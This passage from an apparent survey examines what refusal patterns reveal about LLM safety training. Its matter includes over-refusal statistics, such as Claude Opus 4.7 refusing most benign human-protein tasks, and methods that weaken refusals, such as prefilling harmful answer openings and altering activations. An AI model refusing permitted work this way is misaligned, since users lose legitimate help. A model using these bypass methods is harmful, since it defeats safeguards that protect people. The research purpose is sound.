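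By August 2026, leading models differed little on XSTest. The six models in Jordan's screen refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its prompts, or one to seven prompts. Developers may have fixed the problem that XSTest measures, or they may have trained on its prompts, which have been public since 2023. The same models still differ widely on OR-Bench-Hard, another older set. The 2025 set FalseReject had the widest range, from 15.2% for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.2% for Haiku 4.5. All these rates exclude filter blocks.

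A high refusal rate on FalseReject shows that a model refuses many harmless requests, but not what triggers those refusals. To find the triggers, the researcher also needs riskier versions of the same requests.

### RefusalBench and Youden's J

Weidener and colleagues built RefusalBench at their company, Applied Scientific Intelligence. It has 141 prompts in 47 triples. Each triple sets the same protein-design task for three targets. The benign target is a human protein. The borderline target comes from a dangerous organism, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The dual-use target is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. In May 2026 the researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models, with the same short system prompt and a temperature of 0.7. Three judge models labelled most of the replies.

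The prompts are matched only loosely. In the one triple that the paper prints, all three prompts ask for a protein that binds to the target, but the dual-use prompt also asks for tighter binding, mentions different software and labels its target as a toxin and a "select agent", the US term for a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. A model could therefore refuse because of the protein or just because of the label.

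To measure how well a model separates the tiers, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, which comes from medical testing:

J = refusal rate on dual-use prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

J is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. For Claude Opus 4.5, J = 1.000 − 0.329 = 0.671. For Opus 4.7 it is 1.000 − 0.766 = 0.234, and for Grok 4.20 it is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787, the highest of the 19. The table gives refusal rates in percent for six models. The "explicitly harmful" column comes from a separate set of 15 harmful prompts with no research purpose.

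| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Explicitly harmful | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 100 | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9 | 91.9 | 100 | 100 | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 100 | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 96.0 | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 100 | 0.038 |

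Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of the prompts, more than any other model, but it refused prompts about human proteins almost as often as those about toxins. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh in overall refusal rate, at 46.3%.

J leaves out the borderline tier, where the models differ most. Opus 4.5's refusal rate rises mostly between human proteins and borderline pathogens, while Grok's rises more evenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro refuses few requests unless they are explicitly harmful. GPT-5.5 refuses slightly fewer borderline prompts than benign ones, so its refusals must depend partly on something other than how dangerous the target is.

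J also counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success, which is debatable because these prompts have a legitimate research purpose. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, might be the start of an antidote. For inferring training, J is better read as a measure of how closely refusals follow the tiers. The live leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, replaces the dual-use prompts in the formula with the 15 explicitly harmful ones, which raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's J from 0.13 to 0.92. It also lists a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of the benign prompts and has a J of 0.43, although two of its three judges were different.

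Counting only refusals also hides partial compliance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 look like opposites by J, but each fully answered 16.2% of the dual-use prompts. Grok refused nearly all the rest, while Gemini partly answered 64.3% of the prompts, usually leaving something out or adding caveats. Nine of the 18 frontier models in the study refused few dual-use prompts but partly answered many. Only about a third of those partial answers came with a safety reason, so many may have been incomplete for other reasons.

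### Did a filter refuse for Claude?

Anthropic's four models account for much of the variation in RefusalBench. Weidener and colleagues estimate that these models had 21 times higher odds of refusing than the rest, after adjusting for task and tier (95% interval 5.7 to 77.6, treating each model as one unit).

Each refusal also has one of 16 reason codes. Of the 2,223 Anthropic refusals, 2,218 (99.8%) have the same code, "safety_policy". Weidener and colleagues think this points to "a small set of canonical refusal templates" rather than case-by-case reasoning. They sensibly attribute the refusals to Anthropic's access path as a whole, but the 99.8% figure is poor evidence of templates, because two refusals with the same code can have entirely different wording. More importantly, the researchers automatically assigned this code to every reply that came back as content-filtered, without showing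 those replies to the judges.

Let F be the number of filter blocks among the 2,223 refusals. The judges saw only the other 2,223 − F refusals and chose "safety_policy" for 2,218 − F of them. That is 99.8% of the refusals they saw if F is 0, and none of five if F is 2,218. The paper doesn't give F, but three of its other results suggest that F is close to 2,223.

- Anthropic's models refused the explicitly harmful prompts in all 300 trials, and every one of those refusals was a filter block.
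- In a follow-up test, the researchers sent 36 of the prompts to five models under four other system prompts, for a total of 3,600 trials. They mention 2,298 unfiltered replies, which leaves 1,302 blocks. The published refusal rates for the two Claude models in that test work out at 705 refusals for Opus 4.7 and 597 for Sonnet 4.6, which also add up to 1,302. Unless this is a coincidence, a filter produced every Claude refusal in the test.
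- Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 gave different outcomes in only six of 703 matched trials. Two models that each wrote their own refusals would be unlikely to agree so closely at a temperature of 0.7, but a shared filter would make them agree.

Anthropic's documents fit this explanation. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic introduced classifiers that monitor inputs and outputs and block some of them, as part of its AI Safety Level 3 standard. It released Opus 4.5 under the same standard.

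Nearly all of the 2,223 refusals were therefore probably filter blocks. Counting the filtered replies in the study's row-level data would show whether this estimate is right. A repeat of the study could easily record filtered replies separately by their stop reason, which Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* confirms for Claude 4 and later models. If the estimate is right, RefusalBench provides little evidence about how Anthropic trained these models to refuse, though it provides much better evidence about what the classifier blocks.

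In the follow-up test, the system prompt had little effect on Claude's overall refusal rates, which varied by 5.6 percentage points for Opus 4.7 and 6.7 for Sonnet 4.6. But Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0% to 86.7% when the system prompt told it to refuse if in doubt. Weidener and colleagues take Claude's stability as a further sign of a filter. That filter may also process the system prompt, however. Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign prompts rose from 41.7% to 61.7% when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher.

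Filters may also explain some of the other models' results. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that OpenAI's API blocked 40% of the legitimate research tasks sent to GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused only 4%.

### The 23 new refusals in Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, based on the majority result of five tries per prompt, and no prompt changed in the other direction. Two of the 23 were borderline scripting tasks. The table groups the other 21, all about human proteins, by task. Its column for the older models (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) is an estimate from the published refusal rates for all four Claude models together.

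| Task | Benign prompts | Refused by each older model (approx.) | Newly refused by Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure prediction | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Protocol design | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Scripting | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Binder design | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Designing new proteins | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Sequence design | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Enzyme design | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Stability optimisation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 15 | 21 |

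The older models' refusals on human proteins mostly involved enzyme and stability tasks. Opus 4.7 also refused nearly all binder design and new-protein tasks. J fell by about 65% because the refusal rate on dual-use prompts was already 100% and couldn't rise along with the rate on human proteins.

Weidener and colleagues report that the refusal rate on human proteins, pooled across the four models, rises from 10.1% for structure prediction to 100% for stability optimisation. They argue that the rate rises with "actionability", meaning how directly someone could use the output to cause harm. They had ranked the tasks by actionability in advance, and they report a rank correlation of 0.976 with the refusal rates, but the correlation calculated from their published ranks and rates is 0.88.

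Much of the gradient's smoothness also comes from pooling results across models. By the estimates above, each of the three older models refused about one binder design prompt in nine, while Opus 4.7 refused all nine, so the pooled refusal rate of 33.9% doesn't describe any single model.

All the changes were from answering to refusing. Anthropic would have produced this pattern by lowering the threshold of an existing classifier, because every prompt above the old threshold would also be above the new one. Broader written rules could have the same effect. Retraining a model would more likely have shifted at least a few prompts in each direction. Weidener and colleagues suggest that the change fits a known side effect of preference training, which can make models too cautious in ambiguous areas. That explanation would not apply if a filter was responsible.

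### The scripting exception

One of the eight task types, bioinformatics scripting, asks for programs that process biological data. Weidener and colleagues included it as a control and expected almost no refusals. At the borderline tier, Anthropic's models refused 35% of the scripting trials and all trials of the other seven types. In their results, the researchers call this "a deliberate policy nuance", meaning that Anthropic treats code about pathogen data differently from the design of pathogen proteins. In their discussion, they say the exception might instead be an oversight and acknowledge that their data can't settle the question.

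The exception is probably real, though it rests on only five prompts. Weidener and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁵, but they treat repeated trials of the same prompt as independent evidence. If we count each prompt once instead, Opus 4.5 seems to have answered four of the 47 borderline prompts, all of them scripting tasks. If refusals had nothing to do with the task, the chance that all four would be scripting tasks is about one in 36,000. The exception was already shrinking by Opus 4.7, which refused three of the five scripting prompts, while Opus 4.5 refused roughly one.

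A deliberate policy is one explanation, but there are at least three others.

- The classifier may react to wording. A request for a script contains programming terms, and perhaps fewer phrases such as "protein binder".
- Its training data may have contained few harmful requests for code, so scripting slipped through by omission.
- Its rules may name a subject that scripting happens to fall outside. In August 2026, Anthropic listed virology, toxicology and molecular design among the dual-use areas in which requests to Fable 5 still went to another model. Fable 5 is newer than the models in RefusalBench, so this is only an analogy. But a rule about molecular design could spare a data-processing script without anyone having decided that code is safer.

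The refusal rates for scripting were 27% for human proteins, 35% for borderline pathogens and 100% for dual-use targets. The rate rose by 8 percentage points from human proteins to borderline pathogens, then by 65 points for dual-use targets, which are toxins and select agents. The larger increase could come from a policy that draws the line there or from a classifier that reacts to the words "toxin" and "select agent". GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern across tasks, refusing scripting more often than structure prediction (97% versus 57% of trials across all tiers). This makes it less likely that any safety system would classify the scripting prompts as harmless.

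### What the shape of a boundary suggests

The four landlord prompts can help separate three kinds of training. In the first, the refusal examples share certain keywords, and the model learns to refuse requests that contain them. In the second, the data contain harmful requests on a topic but no similar harmless ones with helpful answers, so the model also refuses harmless requests on that topic. In the third, the developer trains the model on a rule against producing usable material for deception.

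| Prompt | Keyword-driven examples | No harmless contrast examples | Rule about usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does a letting agent handle a reference? | Answers | Sometimes refuses | Answers |
| How does a letting agent handle a fake reference? | Refuses | Often refuses | Answers |
| Write a reference from a landlord I never had. | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Write a fake reference from a landlord I never had. | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

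If a model refuses requests that contain a certain word but answers similar requests without it, that suggests its fine-tuning examples were keyword-driven. But a word can also change what a request means. In a request for a fake reference, "fake" makes the deception explicit, and a model might reasonably react to that. One test is to use the word innocently in an unrelated request, such as how to clean a fake fur coat. Another is to replace it with "bogus" or "made-up" in the original request. If the model refuses the question about the coat and answers the request for a bogus reference, it is reacting to the word rather than the meaning.

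LatchBio argues that refusals in biology mostly follow surface wording. Its benchmark has 61 routine research tasks full of words such as "pathogen", and 46 tasks that conceal a hazard and avoid obvious warning words. Nearly every configuration it tested refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. This is consistent with a boundary based on keywords, although the two sets differ in content as well as wording. LatchBio also reports that refusal rates on the two sets are closely correlated across configurations (r = 0.91). This is weaker evidence, because the same correlation would arise if some services were more cautious than others about everything.

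Missing contrast examples should produce a wide, blurred boundary. The model reliably refuses harmful requests, refuses many harmless ones close to them, and refuses fewer as the requests move further away, whatever words they contain. Adding harmless contrast examples can sharpen such a boundary. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), this cut refusals on the harmless side from 33% to 4%. But a wide boundary can also be deliberate, as with the safety margin in Anthropic's classifiers. Comparing topics helps distinguish the two causes. A developer might well want a wide margin around pathogens but probably not around landlords' references, so blurred boundaries around both would point to gaps in the data.

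If the model refuses requests because they ask for usable output, it should explain a topic but decline to produce something usable, even when both prompts share the same vocabulary. Jordan's 263 rewrites fit this pattern but don't establish it, because they lack a control that separates wording from the type of output requested. That control would need two more versions of each request, one that keeps the original words but asks for an explanation, and one that uses new words but still asks for something usable. The model should answer the first and refuse the second if it refuses based on output, and do the reverse if its training made it refuse based on keywords.

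These probes could also help explain the scripting exception without involving pathogens, because Anthropic's models also refused many tasks on human proteins. A researcher could request the same enzyme-design task as a written plan and as a script, using the same technical terms in both. If the service refused the plans but answered the scripts, that would show that the form of the output affects refusals. The researcher could then add protein-design terms to a request for a script that only sorts sequence files. If the service refused that request, the wording would matter too.

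## Measuring how much depends on the first words of the reply

A model that has written "I can't help with that" usually goes on to refuse, and one that has begun an answer usually finishes it. Safety training can therefore work almost entirely by changing how replies begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this pattern shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Researchers can measure it precisely on models with public weights, but only roughly on closed ones.

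### Divergence from the base model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far two models' next-token probabilities differ at a given position in a reply. For an aligned model π and the base model π₀ that it was trained from, the divergence at position k is

D_k = Σ_v π(v | x, y_<k) · log[π(v | x, y_<k) / π₀(v | x, y_<k)]

where x is the request, y_<k is the reply so far, and the sum runs over all tokens v. If the two models agree completely, D_k is 0. Suppose the base model starts a refusal 2% of the time and the aligned model 96% of the time. Counting all refusal openings as one token and everything else as another, D₁ = 0.96 · log(0.96/0.02) + 0.04 · log(0.04/0.98), or about 3.6.

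Qi and colleagues calculated this for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, comparing each base model with its chat version. They used 330 harmful instructions, with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. Both models in a pair processed the same answer, so each D_k compares them after identical text. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. After the first words of a harmful answer, the chat models predicted the rest much as the base models did.

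The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h to a prompt x is P(h₁ | x) · P(rest of h | x, h₁), where h₁ is the first token of h. Training can make this product tiny by lowering only the first factor. The model then refuses harmful requests in ordinary use, even though the second factor has hardly changed.

Some of the early divergence between a chat model and its base may have nothing to do with safety, because post-training also changes how the model opens ordinary replies. Measuring the same curve on harmless requests would show how much of the divergence is general.

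In another experiment, the researchers gave the base models the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. Without an opening, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. Across the five refusal openings tested, the rates fell to 2.1–16.4% for Llama-2 and 1.0–14.1% for Gemma. More explicit openings worked better. Llama-2 gave harmful replies 14.4% of the time after "I apologize" but only 2.1% of the time after "I apologize, but I cannot". The base models had learned in pretraining that text that starts as a refusal normally continues as one, so a developer could make such a model look safe by teaching it only the opening.

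However, a reply can be harmless without being a refusal, and base models sometimes produce nonsense. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested the Llama-3.1-8B base model on harmful prompts. Phrase matching counted 16.9% of its replies as refusals, while the benchmarks' judges counted 49.1% as safe. The researchers attribute the gap to incoherent replies. Some of the "safe" continuations in the 2024 experiment may have been incoherent too.

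### Why the effect collects at the start

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three causes. People put the refusal first when they decline something, so the example refusals in training data begin that way too. Training usually penalises drift from the starting model, which favours small changes. And because the model writes from left to right, a change to the first few tokens affects every token after them.

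Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write training examples in which an assistant starts to answer a harmful request and then breaks off. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies. Once the model almost always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalise what follows one.

The penalty for drift doesn't by itself confine the change to the opening. As with refusal templates, if refusing earns a reward higher by Δ, ideal penalised training multiplies the odds of refusing by exp(Δ/β) at every point in the reply. Suppose that factor is 1,000. If the base model's odds of refusing are 1 to 4 at the start, they become 250 to 1. If its odds of breaking off after ten tokens of a harmful answer are 1 to 100,000, they become only 1 to 100. Refusal is then nearly certain at the start but still rare later, because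 the base model so seldom abandons an answer. Real training may raise the later odds even less, since such text rarely comes up during training.

Training data can change how much a refusal depends on the first words of the reply. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful instructions. Half the time the training reply was an ordinary refusal, and half the time it gave 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before refusing. They also included harmless instructions to preserve the model's usual replies to those. The divergence at later positions was much higher than before retraining. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time and the retrained one 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%.

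The original model gave no harmful replies to the same benchmark in ordinary use. A refusal map would therefore probably look much the same for both versions, even though their training differed in a way that matters for safety.

### How much the opening settles

Gu and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. All its refusals began with "I", 96% of them with "I cannot fulfill" and the rest with "I apologize". They then built a defence that records the first token of each of a model's refusals and starts every later reply with one of those tokens, after which the model writes the rest as usual. They report that this makes harmful output much rarer and leaves harmless replies usable.

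For Llama-2, that token would be "I", which also begins many helpful replies. It can lead to a refusal only when the request is harmful, so counting replies that begin with "I" would be a poor measure of refusal.

Longer openings more clearly increase refusals of harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. As a baseline, Chawla and colleagues started the base Llama-3.1-8B's replies with a fixed prefix. Refusals of harmful prompts from the AdvBench benchmark rose from 17.5% to 97.7%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 11.0% to 23.7% on OR-Bench-Hard and from 10.0% to 29.0% on a harmless set from JailbreakBench. The model still didn't refuse about three-quarters of the harmless prompts, so the request still affected whether it refused.

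The AlignBeam method mixes a small aligned model's token probabilities into the first steps of another model's reply. With the base Llama, three mixed steps raised AdvBench refusals from 30.4% to 92.7%, and going beyond six added little. But with six mixed steps, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct began a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so the researchers used 20 steps for that model.

Ordinary language models write a reply from the first word onward, but diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed a short refusal sentence among the blanks before two diffusion models wrote anything else. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew unsafe replies from the base models for each position of the sentence.

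| Base model | No sentence | At the start | One-eighth in | Halfway | Three-quarters in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream-7B | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

The sentence worked best at the start of the reply, but for LLaDA it halved the rate of unsafe replies even when placed three-quarters of the way through. The researchers also fixed a single refusal word in place at different generation steps. Doing so helped the base models in the earliest steps but made little difference after about the eighth. The effect of a word therefore depends on both its position in the reply and the step at which it is generated, and an experiment on an ordinary left-to-right model can't separate the two.

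The models' activations contain signs of a refusal before the first word of the reply. Howard and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding. In all seven models they tested, a randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one at least 99% of the time.

Qwen2.5-7B refuses some JailbreakBench prompts under greedy decoding. When it answered those prompts at temperature 2, 43% of its replies departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. The refusal rate barely fell, so most of these replies must still have refused, but in different words. That would be surprising if the refusal depended on the exact words of the greedy opening.

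### Models that reason before they reply

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before the answer, so their first token may not indicate whether they will refuse. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied small Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on output from R1. The two models from which they drew the most samples usually opened with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused.

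The researchers also tracked a refusal signal in the activations, using directions taken from the ordinary chat versions of the same models. While the models read a harmful prompt, the signal stayed partly aligned with that of the chat versions, but it dropped sharply at the first generated token. The size of the drop varied widely between models, and one model also showed it on harmless prompts, so part of it may reflect the habit of starting with "Okay".

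Starting the reasoning with the single word "Safety" cut harmful replies from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama version and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version. But a safety-themed opening also raised over-refusal scores on XSTest, from 5.2% to 22.4% in the Llama version and from 13.2% to 38.0% in the Qwen version. The fixed prefix also increased over-refusal in the base Llama.

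*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds the drop at the end of the reasoning rather than the start. In reasoning models that do badly on safety tests, its refusal score stayed about as high as in well-aligned models for most of the reasoning, then fell in the last few tokens before the answer. The two papers measure refusal from the activations in different ways, which may explain why their results differ.

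The written reasoning also makes a refusal harder to reverse. Yang, Meier and colleagues altered the activations of DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama version to make it less likely to refuse. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original reasoning, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning with its activations altered.

All these measurements require access to the weights, and they were made on small models. With closed reasoning models, outsiders can see only the visible reply, which may look the same no matter where the model decides whether to refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues compared four pairs of models run with and without reasoning and found that the features of their refusals differed by only 2.0 percentage points on average.

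Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, tried to fix the point at which a model decides whether to refuse. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent, write a one-word decision, and then reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewarded a decision to refuse in conversations built from harmful requests and a decision to comply in harmless ones. They compared the trained model with the same model given the same instructions but not this training. The divergence between the two was spread over the early part of the reply, peaked near the decision and then faded. They conclude that their training moved the safety effect from the opening words to the assessment and decision.

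Their curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. They measured the divergence on ordinary replies from the original model, which had not been told to write an assessment or a decision. They marked the decision's position on the curve using token counts from other replies. Their "base" models were already instruction-tuned, so the curve shows only the effect of the added training, unlike the 2024 comparison. A more convincing, direct test used 104 harmful final turns, where they filled in the decision to refuse and let the model write only the reply. Even without the added training, both models replied safely every time.

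### DeepSeek-R1-70B's empty reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-70B often opens its reasoning section, closes it immediately and refuses. Rager and colleagues call this empty reasoning "thought suppression" and checked how well it predicts refusal on a balanced set of 300 replies from their topic crawl. It preceded 96% of the refusals, and 60% of the replies that had it were refusals.

If the set had 150 refusals and 150 other replies, these figures imply that about 144 of the refusals and 96 of the other replies had empty reasoning. Empty reasoning is therefore weak evidence of a refusal, since it was only 1.5 times as common among refusals. When a reply does contain reasoning, that is much better evidence of an answer, because only about six of the 60 such replies were refusals. These proportions apply to topics from the crawl and could be very different for everyday requests.

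The replies that had empty reasoning but weren't refusals included short harmless answers and longer ones that followed the Chinese Communist Party's official positions. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had memorised the replies. DeepSeek may have fine-tuned it on questions paired with finished answers and no reasoning, which would explain both the refusals and the official positions. Nobody outside the company can check this.

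To see whether empty reasoning causes refusals, Rager and colleagues forced it on 100 harmless queries that the model normally answers. The model refused three, including one about types of tea and their origins. Empty reasoning is therefore not enough to make the model refuse. The experiment doesn't show its effect on sensitive topics, where it might matter more.

They also compared the model's scores (logits) for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first token after the reasoning. Let Δ be the logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Okay", which equals log(P(Sorry)/P(Okay)). They divided Δ with empty reasoning by Δ with full reasoning and got S = 3.43 ± 1.21. They read a ratio above 1 as evidence that empty reasoning makes refusal more likely, but this holds only if Δ with full reasoning is positive. The numbers in this table are invented.

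| Δ with full reasoning | Δ with empty reasoning | S | Odds of "Sorry" over "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.43 | 3.43 | Rise about 11-fold |
| −1 | −3.43 | 3.43 | Fall about 11-fold |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | Rise about 7-fold |

Rager and colleagues report S without the two differences behind it. The queries were harmless and the model normally answered them, so "Sorry" may well have been less likely than "Okay", which would make Δ negative and reverse their conclusion. But final answers may also rarely start with "Okay", in which case Δ could be positive. Until the sign of Δ is known, S doesn't support a conclusion. Subtracting one Δ from the other would avoid the problem, because a positive result always means that "Sorry" gained on "Okay".

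### What an outsider can measure on a closed model

An outsider can only use cruder substitutes for the divergence in a closed model, because the calculation requires probabilities from both the base model and the aligned model.

Some APIs have returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. With these, one query can show, for example, that a model is 8% likely to start with "Sorry", which would otherwise take many queries to estimate. For a model like Llama-2, whose refusals all start with "I", the outsider would have to look at the probabilities of the second and third tokens too. If the model does hidden reasoning before it replies, the probabilities apply only to that run of reasoning, and the outsider should average over several runs.

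If a service allows prefilling, the outsider can choose the first words of the reply. Anthropic's API allowed it when Rager and colleagues ran their crawler on Claude Haiku 3.5, but developers can add or withdraw such features with any new model. Only the current documentation for the exact model reliably shows whether it offers prefilling or log-probabilities. The outsider can measure how much depends on those words without using harmful content, by sending harmless requests, starting each reply with a refusal, and counting how often the model answers anyway.

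Repeated sampling works on any service that lets replies vary. In a model that writes from left to right without hidden reasoning, the chance of a refusal after a given opening is the same whether the model produced that opening or a researcher supplied it. The outsider can therefore send one prompt many times, sort the replies by how they open, and calculate

E = P(refuses | refusal opening) − P(refuses | any other opening)

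Suppose 60 of 100 replies open with refusal wording and 57 of those go on to refuse, while 4 of the other 40 refuse. Then E = 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. The judge should see each reply without its opening words, because the opening may otherwise determine the label. The prompt also has to lie near the refusal boundary, or one kind of opening will hardly ever occur.

This measure is unreliable for models with hidden reasoning. If the reasoning determines that the model will refuse, it shapes both the opening and the rest of the reply, so E will be close to 1 even if the opening has no influence of its own. For such models, the output token count may be more useful. If the count includes hidden reasoning, subtracting the visible tokens gives the length of that reasoning. Very short reasoning before refusals on one topic would resemble DeepSeek-R1-70B's pattern.

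Replies that change course are also informative. Going by the judges' labels in Jordan's screen, at least 36% of the GPT-5 mini replies that phrase matching flagged as refusals were not refusals. A refusal phrase constrains the rest of GPT-5 mini's reply much less than one might expect from the work on Llama-2, although some of these replies may have declined one part of a request and answered the rest.

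Switches in the other direction, from compliance to refusal, seem to be rare. Howard and colleagues used a list of refusal openings to detect refusals, and it missed between 2.5% and 20.3% of them, depending on the model. Only 4.3% of the missed refusals began as if complying and declined later. Most opened with pushback, deflection or refusal wording that wasn't on the list. But the replies in this study were at most 128 tokens long, so it would have missed any refusal that came after that point.

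### What early dependence suggests about the objective

If a model's refusals depend heavily on the first words of the reply, its training probably included few examples of recovering from a bad start. This dependence is weak evidence about the training method, because several methods can produce it. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary refusals can, because the example replies refuse from the start. DPO can too, since a preferred refusal and a rejected answer usually differ from the first word, and widening the probability gap between them there is enough to reduce the loss. Reinforcement learning with either a reward model or a written rule can also produce it if the model is graded only on its own replies and those nearly always open safely.

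A model that does recover from a bad start is more informative, because ordinary refusal examples don't explain recovery well. Training on recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues would explain it, but other training might too. Ma and colleagues used no such examples, and their Llama model still became much better at resisting the continuation of a harmful answer, although their Qwen3 model improved only slightly. On a closed service, an output filter that stops a reply midway can also look like recovery unless the outsider checks the stop reason.

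Comparing topics within one model may reveal more than a single figure for all topics. Suppose a model without hidden reasoning refuses requests about weapons no matter how its reply begins, but refuses requests for forged references only when it starts with its usual apology. General habits of style would affect both topics, so the difference would suggest that the developer trained the model more thoroughly on weapons, or used different kinds of examples for the two topics. Pretraining could also contribute, if the base model was already more likely to stop partway through an answer about weapons.

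## What training with known data does to refusals

To infer a model's safety training from its refusals, an outsider has to know what refusals a given kind of training would produce. Nobody outside the company can test this on a closed model, but researchers can fine-tune open models on data they chose and measure how refusals change. Most of these experiments use models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, so they are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size in a leading commercial model.

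### Refusals in public training data

Developers rarely publish their refusal data, so for *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets for fine-tuning chat models and sorted them into 16 categories. Some categories cover things a model should not do, such as helping with a crime or revealing private details, and others cover things it cannot do, such as drawing a picture or describing events after its training ended. More than half of the refusals came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so other models had written them.

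GPT-4o proposed the labels, and one person checked each. For 501 of the refusals, four people also chose labels independently. All four chose the same single category for 27% of these refusals, and together they named at least four categories for 10%. The researchers had picked unusual refusals for this test, which lowered the agreement. But many of the refusals were also a single short sentence that gave no reason, so the annotators had to guess the reason from the request. An outsider studying a closed model has no training records and will find it even harder to work out why a developer included a refusal.

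The counts don't show how common each kind of refusal is in the datasets, because the researchers searched for replies that resembled refusals they already had. None of the refusals they collected concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The study also doesn't measure how closed models refuse, because it uses models such as GPT-4o only as labellers. Even the best language model matched the majority label only about half the time. The researchers couldn't assess OpenAI's o1 because it often refused the labelling task.

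### How many examples it takes

A few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on different mixtures, each combining 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples came from questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the questions as instructions and wrote the replies, most of which were refusals.

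With no safety examples, 44 of the first 50 replies to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples (2–5% of the training mixture) was enough to make the replies much less harmful, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. At 2,000 examples (9%), the model responded with needless caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Results for LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B were similar.

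Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, repeated the training on three newer base models, using 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 safety examples. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, and Qwen2.5-1.5B more than 75%. At the same time, the refusal rate for harmless prompts that look harmful rose above 20%. In the early and middle parts of training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms.

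Whether the safety examples are phrased as questions or instructions also affects what a model refuses. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on matching instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions complied more often with malicious instructions. If a closed model refuses questions on a topic but follows instructions on it, its safety data may have contained mostly questions. One would expect the opposite pattern from a rule against usable output.

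Asking a model for its opinion reveals less about its safety training than giving it an instruction. Even the LLaMA model trained with no safety examples usually gave a safe answer when Bianchi and colleagues asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it often complied when they told it to write an argument for the same claim.

### Why training catches harmless requests

A harmful request usually has harmless parts, and a model can learn to refuse those too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these parts refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. One of their training requests asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. GPT-4o turned it into a request to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". It did the same for the other harmful training requests, which gave 248 harmless versions. It then reworded these versions in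 three steps, each further from the original.

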